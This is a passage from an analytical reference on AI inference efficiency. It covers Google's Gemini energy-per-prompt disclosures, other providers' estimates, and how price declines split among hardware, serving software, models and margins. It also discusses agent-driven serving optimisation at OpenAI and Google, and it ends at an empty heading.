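*AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median prompt had used 7.91 Wh a year earlier, so energy per prompt fell 33-fold. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and 1.4 to better use of machines, which is 90% and 10% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Google also reports a 44-fold fall in carbon emissions per prompt, but that includes a further factor of 1.4 from cleaner electricity, which doesn't make serving more efficient.

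It would be easy to conclude that serving engineering contributed only a tenth of the gain. But the paper never says which techniques make up the factor of 23. It only lists the efforts that probably contributed to the overall gains, and the headings don't separate models from serving:

| Google's heading | Main techniques | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model architectures | mixture of experts, optional reasoning, efficient attention | mostly cheaper models |
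| Algorithms and quantization | narrower number formats | kernels, and chips that support the formats |
| Inference and serving | speculative decoding, distillation, larger batches | serving software and smaller models |
| Software stack | compiler, kernels, system for running models across chips | serving software |
| Custom hardware | TPUs, Google's own AI chips | chips |
| Idling | moving models between machines as demand changes | serving software |

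The factors of 23 and 1.4 multiply to about 32, so they account for nearly all of the fall. Any saving from speculative decoding, kernels or new chips must be included in one of them, and most of it is probably in "model improvements".

If, for example, speculative decoding contributed a factor of 1.8 and kernels and quantization another 1.5, more efficient models and new chips would account for the remaining factor of 8.5. Serving software's share of the fall in energy per query, including better use of machines, would then be 38% instead of 10%.

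Google lists distillation under serving, although it produces a different, smaller model. Savings from serving and from changes to the model also depend on each other. Elsworth and colleagues note that smaller models let Google run larger batches within the same response times.

The role of hardware is also unclear. The paper describes the 33-fold gain as "driven by software efficiencies", while Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), credits both software and hardware. Vahdat and colleagues report that Google's Ironwood chip causes about 3.7 times less carbon emission per unit of computation than the earlier TPU v5p. If Google moved Gemini to newer chips during the year, those chips account for some of the factor of 23.

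### A median that depends on one model

Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rather than measuring each prompt separately, and rank the models from lowest to highest. Their "median" is the average for the model that serves the middle prompt in this ranking. They chose a median because a small number of very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would distort an overall average.

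The drawback is that the median can jump when users move from one model to another. Suppose a small model uses 0.25 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 5 Wh:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts served by the small model | 40% | 55% |
| Google's kind of median | 5 Wh | 0.25 Wh |
| Average over all prompts | 3.1 Wh | 2.4 Wh |

The median falls 20-fold and the average only 23%, although neither model has become more efficient. Something like this may have happened at Google. Google's paper doesn't name the models behind either median, and Mytton writes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that it is safe to assume Google replaced models during the year. He also points out that the paper doesn't define a prompt precisely and gives no figures per token or for the prompts that use the most energy.

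The paper charts emissions per prompt over the year but doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from switching models and how much from serving the same model more efficiently.

AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) adds that nobody can check the results, because Google did not release its data. Vahdat and Dean partly concede these points in a footnote, which says that no independent third party has verified the figures and that the median can change with new models and user behaviour. Other critics have focused on water. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports the objection that Google leaves out the water that power plants use, but this omission doesn't affect the energy breakdown.

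Google's starting point, 7.91 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024, also looks unusually high. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month. If both figures are roughly right, Google's median prompt used about 26 times as much energy as a query to a leading rival. Part of the 33-fold fall may then have been Google catching up, in which case other providers could not expect a similar gain.

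### Other figures for ordinary queries

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, he didn't explain what the figure includes or how the company arrived at it. The next month, the French AI company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment that gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. Willison notes that it doesn't separate training energy from inference energy. Neither company reported a change over time.

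Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per GPT-4o query assumes that the model uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 500 tokens, which takes about 100 trillion operations. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would finish in a tenth of a second and use less than a tenth of the estimated energy. Most of the estimate therefore comes from an assumption about how far below full speed the GPU runs. Estimates like this assume a level of serving efficiency, so we can't use them to measure it.

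Microsoft's researchers used measured speeds instead. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took benchmark results for open models on H100 servers and applied this formula:

energy per query in Wh = server power in kW × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × data-centre overhead ÷ 3.6

For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median was 0.31 Wh per query with about 300 output tokens.

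| Source | Figure | Basis | How it divides past gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh, median prompt | measured | 23× models, 1.4× machine use |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh, average query | not explained | no division |
| Mistral | 1.14 g CO₂e, 400-token answer | life-cycle assessment | no division |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh, typical query | estimated | no division |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh, median query | calculated from benchmarks | no division |

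Oviedo and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier models to smaller models, better hardware and better serving, but they don't say how much each contributed.

The figures agree surprisingly well, but the serving system can change them a great deal. For Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit numbers, Oviedo and colleagues cite 1.72 Wh per query from the AI Energy Score benchmark, which runs one request at a time, and 0.08 Wh from a test under production-like conditions. The 21-fold gap comes largely from batching and better serving software, though the answers may also have differed in length. Large providers stopped serving one request at a time years ago, so this saving can't explain a recent fall in prices.

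DeepSeek's one-day figures from early 2025 suggest that even an estimate that assumes production-like conditions can be far too high. DeepSeek used roughly 227 servers to generate 168 billion output tokens that day. If each server drew 7.1 kilowatts, as Oviedo and colleagues assume for an H100 server, and data-centre overhead added 20%, then 300 output tokens took about 0.08 Wh, including prompt processing. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek R1, nearly eight times as much. Even if DeepSeek's servers ran at their maximum power, the estimate would be about five times as high as the actual use.

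DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same design, and DeepSeek runs them on chips similar to the H100, so most of this gap probably comes from the serving system. The benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues used ran R1 on ten GPUs, while DeepSeek spread each model's experts over many servers.

### Microsoft's forecast

Oviedo and colleagues also forecast how much further energy per query could fall with techniques that providers already use or will soon adopt. They estimate a factor of 1.5 to 10 from models, 1.5 to 5 from serving and 1.5 to 2.5 from hardware and data centres. Since nobody is likely to reach the top of every range at once, they combine more moderate values:

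| Scenario | Models | Serving | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.5× | 2× | 1.5× | about 8× |
| Optimistic | 4× | 2.5× | 2× | 20× |

On a logarithmic scale, serving contributes about a third of the gain in both scenarios, and models contribute a little under half. However, the categories differ from Google's. Oviedo and colleagues count quantization and FlashAttention as model improvements, although both depend on kernels. They count sending easy questions to a smaller model as a serving improvement, although the saving comes from the model's size. Reclassifying quantization and FlashAttention would raise serving's share, and reclassifying the use of smaller models would lower it.

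A June 2026 Microsoft summary of the study lists a 5- to 10-fold gain from model improvements. In the study, that range applies only to distillation, and the range for all model improvements starts at 1.5-fold.

### Reasoning and agents

Longer answers use far more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh for a reasoning query with about 5,000 output tokens, and they cite a measurement of 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek R1 on B200 GPUs, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. The figures that Google and OpenAI published are for typical chatbot prompts and are a poor guide to the energy used by answers this long.

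Companies had not supplied this missing information by the autumn of 2026. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use. Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the previous year's 33-fold figure, as The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing figures. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* covers chat and coding-agent sessions. The group measures open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. Heatmap News reports that larger models such as Claude Opus used nearly four times as much energy as smaller ones such as Claude Haiku. This comparison gives every model the same number of tokens, so it excludes any saving from shorter answers. It would probably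 also miss savings that users can't observe, such as those from running larger batches at the same speed.

Energy estimates for coding agents depend heavily on how much energy a cache read takes. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* converts the token counts from one user's Claude Code sessions into energy. The median session used about 600 Wh, equal to 2,500 of Google's median prompts. But the estimate ranges from 250 to 1,200 Wh, depending on whether a cache read takes 1% or 25% as much energy as the baseline, which is presumably new input. The effect of prefix caching, one of the largest savings for agents, is therefore assumed in this estimate.

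*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) derives the energy used by different kinds of tokens partly from Anthropic's prices. That may be reasonable for a rough estimate, but the result can't be used as independent evidence about why prices fell.

In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton recommends measuring energy per completed task, because one request to an agent can trigger many model calls. A company could then report whether it saved energy by serving each token more efficiently or by using fewer tokens, which none of these disclosures does.

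### From energy to cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving a model. With the power figures above, each H100 accounts for about 1.07 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the data-centre overhead. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 11 cents an hour, or about 5% of a $2 hourly cost. At the same price, the electricity for a million of Google's median prompts would cost $24.

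An energy saving therefore lowers cost substantially only if it also reduces machine time per token. The table starts from the same H100 and treats everything except electricity as a fixed hourly cost.

| Change | Energy per token | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Software doubles output at the same power | −50% | −50% |
| Software doubles output, but power rises 20% | −40% | −49% |
| Power falls 20% at the same output | −20% | −1% |
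| A new chip doubles output at the same power, but its fixed costs are twice as high | −50% | −3% |

Improvements in serving software usually resemble the first two rows, so energy savings are a reasonable guide to cost savings. For a new chip they can be a poor guide, which is one reason to be careful with vendors' claims about tokens per watt. Keeping machines busier can reduce cost more than energy use, because an idle machine draws less power than a busy one but costs its owner nearly as much.

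Saving energy can be worth more than the money it takes off the electricity bill if a company can't get enough power. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can sell more tokens if each takes less energy, even when its electricity bill is trivial.

In Google's paper, manufacturing emissions per prompt are a better guide to cost than energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues spread most of the emissions from making an AI machine over the hours it works, and they attribute a 36-fold fall in these emissions per median prompt to fewer machine-hours. If a machine-hour cost Google the same in both years, its hardware cost per median prompt also fell about 36-fold. But newer machines may cost more per hour, and the emissions figure, like the energy figure, depends on which model serves the median prompt.

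## What share of the price decline belongs to serving and kernel work?

Google's energy figures combine the effects of serving and model changes, and the other disclosures give no breakdown. Price data are more useful, and two studies have used them to divide the decline among its causes. Neither study separates serving software from better models, so their results only set upper and lower limits on the share due to serving and kernel work. Narrowing that range requires evidence in which the model, and ideally the chip, stays the same.

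### Log shares

When several factors multiply to give the total fall in price, each factor's log share is

log share = ln(factor) ÷ ln(total fall)

If cheaper hardware cuts the price by a factor of 1.5, and models that are cheaper to run and more efficient serving each halve it, the price falls sixfold. On a log scale, serving accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or 39%, of the decline.

The share depends on which price decline is being explained. OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna probably involved neither a new model nor new chips, so serving improvements and changes in margins would explain all of it. Over two years in which customers change models every few months, better models account for a large share of the decline. The share also depends on the starting date, because techniques that providers were already using then can't explain the decline that followed.

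The order of crediting the changes can matter just as much. In the earlier comparison of Qwen3-32B with GPT-OSS-120B, serving's share of the joint gain was 15% in one order and slightly over 100% in the other. Averaging the two gives 62%, but averaging is one convention for splitting a joint gain, and a different one would give a different number.

### Gundlach and colleagues' split

Anyone with GPUs can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of serving it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the price decline among open models as mostly technical, and the extra decline among closed models as a sign of shrinking margins. They then divide the open-model trend by the rate at which hardware gets cheaper and call the remainder, about a threefold fall per year, algorithmic progress.

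Tadepalli summarises the result as a factor of 3 for algorithms and 1.3 for hardware, which gives log shares of 81% and 19% of the technical decline. The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's finding that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which divides the cost of a given amount of computing by 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. Their tables therefore give 77% and 23% for GPQA Diamond instead, and correcting the conversion would give 83% and 17%.

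The table extends the split to margins. It uses the trend for all models in place of a trend for closed models alone.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Log share | AIME | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Everything else | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

The margin share is four times as large on the maths test as on the science test, although the same companies were selling the same kinds of models. Part of the difference is probably noise. For GPQA Diamond, the science test, the 90% confidence intervals run from 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and from 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones, so they are consistent with a margin factor of 1.

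The threefold figure also depends on the main sample's filter, which removes models that are both worse and more expensive than an older one. Across all the open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware improvement alone. The filter is reasonable because customers have no reason to buy the models it removes, but the filtered result describes the best available offers and is weak evidence about a typical provider.

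The threefold figure is a rough upper limit on how much serving work contributed. Gundlach and colleagues also include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs in algorithmic progress, and none of these is serving work. The limit is only rough because the figure is a net result. If newer models write longer answers, each test costs more, so serving software could have cut costs by more than threefold.

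### Du's residual

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, credits hardware with even less. Economists often measure productivity as a residual, the growth in output left over after subtracting the contribution of known inputs such as machines and labour. Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in token costs to the residual and −0.9% to GPU hardware.

Du doesn't show how these figures were calculated. They add up to 102.8%, so some other input, which Du doesn't name, must have raised costs a little. The hardware figure is also hard to believe. The headline decline is 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. At a 1.3-fold improvement per year, hardware alone would have become 3.4 times cheaper to use in that time, which is 19% of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Du may have looked at GPU prices without adjusting for how much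 more work newer GPUs do.

Du interprets the residual as innovation in software and model design, but because the data are list prices, a lower profit margin would raise it in the same way. So would a smaller model or an error in measuring quality. Du also argues that competition sped up the decline after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. If so, competition accounts for part of the residual.

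Du's other estimates show how much the result depends on the period and the measure. Du's index of quality per dollar rose 4.1-fold during 2024 but only 3.5% the following year, while Gundlach and colleagues found rapid price declines in a period ending in November 2025. The index divides a model's quality score by its price, so a weak model at one cent per million tokens can rank above every strong one. In March 2026, only two of 318 models were on Du's efficiency frontier, and both were weak and very cheap. Such an index can miss large price cuts among better models.

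### The case for hardware

The long-run trend of 1.3-fold a year may be too low for this period. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when Blackwell chips began to replace Hopper. Chips bought in 2025 provided on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If every token had become cheaper at that rate, hardware would account for 42% of the technical decline on GPQA Diamond.

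Providers don't replace all their chips every year, however. Epoch AI's quarterly figures allow a rough estimate for all the chips in use. The total performance of chips sold since the start of 2023, divided by the total spent on them, was 1.6 times as high in September 2025 as in March 2024. That is a rise of about 1.4-fold a year, or 22% of the technical decline. The estimate leaves out chips sold before 2023 and assumes that new chips go into use immediately and none are retired.

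Hardware probably lowered costs more for companies that design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Google pays what the chip costs to make, while H100 buyers also pay NVIDIA's margin.

These figures describe peak arithmetic, but decode depends more on memory bandwidth, which has improved less per dollar. On the other hand, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it calculates with, so doing four times as many operations in 4 bits as in 16 doesn't count as an improvement. Using 4 bits does save money, but it requires both a chip that supports the format and kernels that use it, so the saving can't be attributed entirely to either.

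### The case for better models

Comparing prices on a single date holds chips and much of the software constant. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, compares what different companies charged for the same open models around January 2025. The lowest price per million tokens was $0.90 for a model with 405 billion weights and $0.20 for one with 70 billion. A developer who could get the larger model's performance from the smaller one would have cut the price by a factor of 4.5 without any new kernels.

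An earlier study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used this kind of data to estimate how quickly inference was becoming more efficient. They compared open models of different ages, nearly all at May 2025 prices, and found that the price of reaching a given score on a knowledge test fell 3- to 12-fold with each year of release date, depending on the method. They note that every provider was using current hardware, so the trend excludes hardware progress. By the same logic, it excludes any serving improvement that helps old and new models equally. If better models alone cut prices 3- to 12-fold a year, they would account for all of the later threefold estimate, leaving nothing for serving software.

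That conclusion is too strong, because hosts may not bother to lower the price of an old model that few people use, which would make newer models look better by comparison. Newer models also tend to get more attention from kernel engineers. The comparison still suggests that better models account for much of what Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress.

Research on training gives a more modest figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold estimate with an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Tadepalli treats the similarity between such rates as agreement and averages them. But the similarity is misleading for dividing the credit, because the number of weights grows only with about the square root of training computation. A 2.8-fold drop in training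 computation therefore means about 1.7 times fewer weights, which makes each token about 1.7 times cheaper. That leaves a factor of nearly 2 a year for serving software, distillation, overtraining and sparse designs together.

Sparse designs may have lowered prices less than they reduced the computation per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its weights for each token. But MIRI found that hosts generally priced mixture-of-experts models like dense models of a size between their active and total parameter counts, often closer to the total. The reason could be costly serving or a higher markup, as with the early prices of GPT-OSS-120B.

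### The case for thinner margins

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed several hundred models on the marketplace OpenRouter and found that open models were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. If most of that gap is profit, competition could cut prices severalfold without any engineering.

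The original GPT-4 gives an idea of how much shrinking margins could have contributed. MIRI compared its price with what hosts charged for open models, adjusting for GPT-4's rumoured size. It estimated that the price was 2, 4.5 or 18 times the serving cost, depending on whose prices it used for comparison, and the analyst's overall guess was between 1 and 10 times. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years. If the price started at 10 times the serving cost and the markup then disappeared, margins would account for a third of that fall on a log scale. They would account for a tenth if it started at 2 times.

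Even the third is probably too high. MIRI estimated GPT-4's cost from early 2025 prices, which reflect two years of better chips and software, so its estimate overstates the original markup. The price gap between open and closed models may also reflect abilities that benchmarks miss. Open models had less than 30% of usage on OpenRouter in late 2025, and customers would be unlikely to pay seven times as much for closed models if the two were identical.

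Margins on open models can also change, which weakens the method Gundlach and colleagues use to remove them. The number of companies selling inference through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. So many new sellers could push prices down even if serving costs stayed the same. Some hosts may also sell at a loss to win customers, in which case even the lowest price is a poor guide to cost.

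Price declines caused by competition have to stop when prices reach cost, as Gundlach and colleagues note in the earlier study. Anyone who extrapolates the price trend therefore needs to know how much of it came from shrinking margins.

### The same model at two dates

Tracking the price of one open model over time removes the effect of better models, leaving only the effects of hardware, serving software and hosts' margins. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures what different hosts charged for six open models in 2026. Two of them closely match models in MIRI's data from about a year and a half earlier.

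MIRI gives input three times the weight of output. The last column converts the newer prices to that weighting. The conversion assumes that He et al. weight input and output equally and that output costs three times as much as input, the median ratio in Demirer et al.'s data.

| Model | Lowest price, around January 2025 | Lowest price, 2026 | 2026 price on MIRI's basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | $0.20 | $0.21 | about $0.16 |
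| Llama, 8 billion weights | $0.03 | $0.025 | about $0.02 |

Even after the conversion, the prices fell only about 1.2- and 1.4-fold a year. Hardware progress alone could explain that, which would leave little for serving software. But GPU rents rose in 2026, so hosts may have needed some efficiency gains just to keep prices level. These are also old, dense models that engineers had already optimised. In that respect they resemble the H200, on which Patel and colleagues found no improvement in four months.

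Prices of newly released models follow a very different pattern. According to *Prices Tumble*, the host DeepInfra charged $2.70 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the year Meta released it. The lowest price in MIRI's data around the end of that year was $0.90. If $2.70 was also the lowest price at the time, the model's price fell to a third within months, much too quickly for a change of chips to be the main reason.

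Benchmarks show even faster gains just after a release. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold performance improvement in 26 days, while NVIDIA announced a fivefold gain for DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell. Neither figure can be turned into a yearly rate. A 100-fold gain every 26 days would compound to a factor of about 10^28 in a year, but engineers were fixing software that had barely worked on a new model, which they can do only once per model.

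A low price is also a weaker sign of efficiency if the product is worse. He et al. found that prices for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model varied 8.8-fold between hosts, and its accuracy on maths problems ranged from 56% to 85%. The only hosts that were both reliable and within five points of the best score charged the top price, $0.22. Higher-priced hosts were also consistently faster. A lower price can therefore come from heavier quantization or slower service.

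### Low, middle and high estimates

The following estimates are this reference's own arithmetic. They divide the 5.3-fold yearly fall in the price of a given GPQA Diamond score between April 2024 and November 2025, and they rest on these assumptions:

- **Margins** contributed a factor of 1.15, the ratio between the trends for all models and for open ones.
- **Hardware** contributed 1.4, the estimate above for chips in use.
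- **Serving software** contributed 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0. The low figure extends the gain of at most 9% in six months that Lambda got from software on Llama 3.1 8B. The middle one fits the 1.21-fold gain in six months on Llama 3.1 405B in offline tests, and also the gain of roughly 1.4- to 1.7-fold from a year of new software on the GB200. The high one assumes that a provider adopts good speculative decoding during the year, which saves a factor of 1.7 to 2 at ordinary speeds.
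- **Models** contributed whatever remains, including any change in the number of tokens per task.

Most of the software measurements date from late 2025 and 2026, so the estimates also assume that serving improved at a similar rate a year earlier.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software, yearly factor | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| Models, yearly factor | 2.7× | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Serving software, log share | 11% | 24% | 41% |
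| Models, log share | 60% | 47% | 30% |
| Hardware, log share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Margins, log share | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Serving and kernel work thus accounts for roughly a quarter of the price decline, and plausibly between a tenth and two-fifths. Excluding changes in providers' margins, the low, central and high estimates of its share are 12%, 27% and 45%, far below the ceiling of about 80%. The low estimate fits old dense models on mature chips, and the high estimate fits a large sparse model on new chips. Gains can be larger still on a single new system, as they were for DeepSeek R1 on the GB300, but few providers moved all their traffic to such a system in 2025.

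In the high case, model changes account for a 1.6-fold price decline per year, about what better training methods alone would provide. A larger share for serving would leave no room for savings from distillation or sparse designs, unless longer answers had offset them.

The choice of price trend changes the share even more than the choice of estimate. Here is what happens if serving software always contributes the middle figure of 1.5-fold a year:

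| Price trend | Yearly fall | Serving's log share |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, lowest score range | 1.7× | 76% |
| GPQA Diamond, main sample | 5.3× | 24% |
| AIME, main sample | 11.7× | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond, highest score range | 31× | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4's score, from Epoch AI | 40× | 11% |

Serving accounts for the smallest share of the steepest declines, because a 1.5-fold gain explains little of a 40-fold fall. In the lowest range, serving and hardware together would have cut the price 2.1-fold, which is more than it fell. So either these factors were smaller for cheap, weak models, or something else raised their price. The yearly factor is more useful for planning than the share because it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark.

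### Data that would separate the causes

Providers could use their own records to settle much of the question of what lowered prices, but outsiders can't work out all the necessary figures from a price list. Providers would need to publish serving costs alongside prices to show how much of the decline came from margins. To show how much came from hardware, they would need to report which chips produced the tokens and what an hour on each cost. They could show how much came from the model by reporting active weights, cache size and tokens per task.

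An independent laboratory could still do a useful experiment with open models. It would take an old and a new model with the same score, an old and a new chip, and an old and a new version of a serving system such as vLLM, and run all eight combinations at the same speed per user. It could then measure the effect of each change before and after the others, which would show how much that effect depends on the order of the changes.

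Some of the eight combinations wouldn't run. A 2024 version of vLLM has no kernels for a GB300 and can't load a model with an attention design that appeared in 2026. In those cases, the laboratory would have to decide whether to credit the speed gain to the new chip or model, or to the engineers who later made it usable.

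## What has automating this work saved so far?

AI agents now do some of the engineering that makes a new chip or model usable. In July 2026 OpenAI published figures for how much its agents had saved in its own service, and the next day it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. We can therefore compare the price cut with the engineering that OpenAI credits for it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own serving system

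The three GPT-5.6 models, from largest to smallest, are Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes four kinds of work that Sol did through Codex, the company's coding agent.

| Work | What Sol did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | found calculations to do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and rewrote production kernels | 20% lower serving cost |
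| Speculative decoding | ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, then launched and monitored the training | over 15% better "token-generation efficiency" |
| Load balancing | looked for imbalances in live traffic and tested new routing rules | "dramatically" lower cost, no figure |
| Configuration | searched for the best batching, cache and sharding settings for each workload | no figure |

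OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that the company maintains. The company had never tuned the configuration systematically before, because there were too many combinations for engineers to test.

OpenAI's price announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes Sol's role more cautiously. It places the work "within a human-led process" and says the kernels "helped" lower the cost by 20%, so other changes may account for part of that figure.

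To combine the two gains, suppose that the better draft model lets the same hardware generate 15% more tokens. Each token then costs 1 ÷ 1.15, or 87%, of what it did before. The kernels reduce the cost to 80%, and the two together reduce it to about 70%:

0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.696

Together, the two gains save 30%, a factor of 1.44. Luna's price fell by a factor of 5, so on a log scale they account for 23% of the drop (ln 1.44 ÷ ln 5). Something else must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

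The calculation assumes that both gains fully apply to Luna, which is uncertain. The price announcement refers to the cost of serving "the model" in a passage about Sol. "Token-generation efficiency" might also describe decode alone. In the earlier H100 example with speculative decoding, prefill takes about half the GPU time, so making decode 15% faster would cut the cost of a request by only 6%. If the 20% already includes the gain from the better draft model, adding that gain separately would count it twice.

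| Reading of OpenAI's figures | Fall in serving cost | Log share of Luna's price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Both gains apply to the whole cost | 30% | 23% |
| The draft model speeds up decode only | 25% | 18% |
| The 20% includes the draft model | 20% | 14% |

OpenAI doesn't give a starting date for the 20% either. If Sol did part of the work before the company set Luna's first price in June, that price already reflected some of the saving.

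Even so, a factor of 1.44 would be a large gain for a provider of this size, close to the middle estimate of 1.5 for a year of serving work across the market. But new models often start with poorly tuned software, so OpenAI may not be able to repeat the gain on a model it has served for a year.

### Three models and three price cuts

| Model | Input, before | Input, after | Output, before | Output, after | Cut |
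|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | $1.20 | 80% |
| Terra | $2.50 | $2.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 | 20% |
| Sol | $5.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 | none |

If serving all three models became 30% cheaper, OpenAI passed about two-thirds of the saving on to Terra's customers and none to standard Sol customers. It instead offered Sol's customers a Fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The August discount on Sol, 20% on input and a third on output, was about the size of the savings OpenAI had disclosed, while Luna's price cut was far larger.

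Load balancing and configuration could have helped Luna more than the other models, but to explain the whole cut, they would have had to make each GPU produce 3.5 times as many Luna tokens. In the H100 example, a provider whose GPUs were idle 60% of the time could produce only 2.5 times as many tokens by keeping them busy around the clock. OpenAI writes that demand is growing faster than its capacity, so its GPUs were probably not idle that much. A 3.5-fold gain is possible if the original configuration suited Luna badly, but OpenAI doesn't report that it did.

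It is more plausible that OpenAI accepted a thinner margin. If Luna's gross margin was 71% at the old price, the disclosed savings alone would let OpenAI break even at the new price. If it was 80%, OpenAI would still have a margin of about 30% at the new price. Starting margins of 71% to 80% are plausible for a small model, since DeepSeek calculated a theoretical margin of 85% at its own, much lower list prices.

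OpenAI also had a strong reason to accept less. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had been on sale since April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, as Woolf recounts. Luna's launch prices were 7 and 21 times as high. After the cut they were 1.4 and 4.3 times as high. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks. (Axios is apparently counting from a later date than the June announcement.)

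The cut also made Luna more competitive on price with American rivals. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, notes that Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and was now a fifth of it. Luna was also cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison moved a demonstration site from that model to Luna the same day.

A company short of GPUs has another reason to make its smallest model cheap. OpenAI suggests that customers use Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to carry it out. Every task that moves from Sol to Luna frees hardware, which may be worth more to OpenAI than the revenue it gives up by discounting Luna. This is speculation, but it would help explain why the discounts were so uneven.

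So the agents' work probably made the cut cheaper for OpenAI to offer, and competition probably determined its size.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google reported production savings from automated engineering more than a year earlier. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives three results that bear on computing costs:

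- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It had been in use for over a year.
- A matrix-multiplication kernel became 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini models by 1%.
- A FlashAttention kernel became up to 32.5% faster. Google gives no figure for the effect on a whole system.

Amdahl's law implies that the matrix-multiplication kernel took only about 5% of training time. The same law limits the gain from the faster attention kernel. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-weight model, a 32.5% faster attention kernel would speed up prefill by about 1% for a 3,500-token prompt and 16% for a 100,000-token one.

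These are small percentages of a very large bill, and Google's engineers had already optimised the code. Outside companies with less-tuned software gained more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that the software company Schrödinger made its molecular simulation models roughly four times as fast, and that Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The update reports that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. But it gives no figure for the money these policies save or for the cost of serving Gemini.

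According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, by a measure Anthropic publishes. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind it. The measure tracks who does the work, so it can't be converted into a saving per token.

### METR's kernel study

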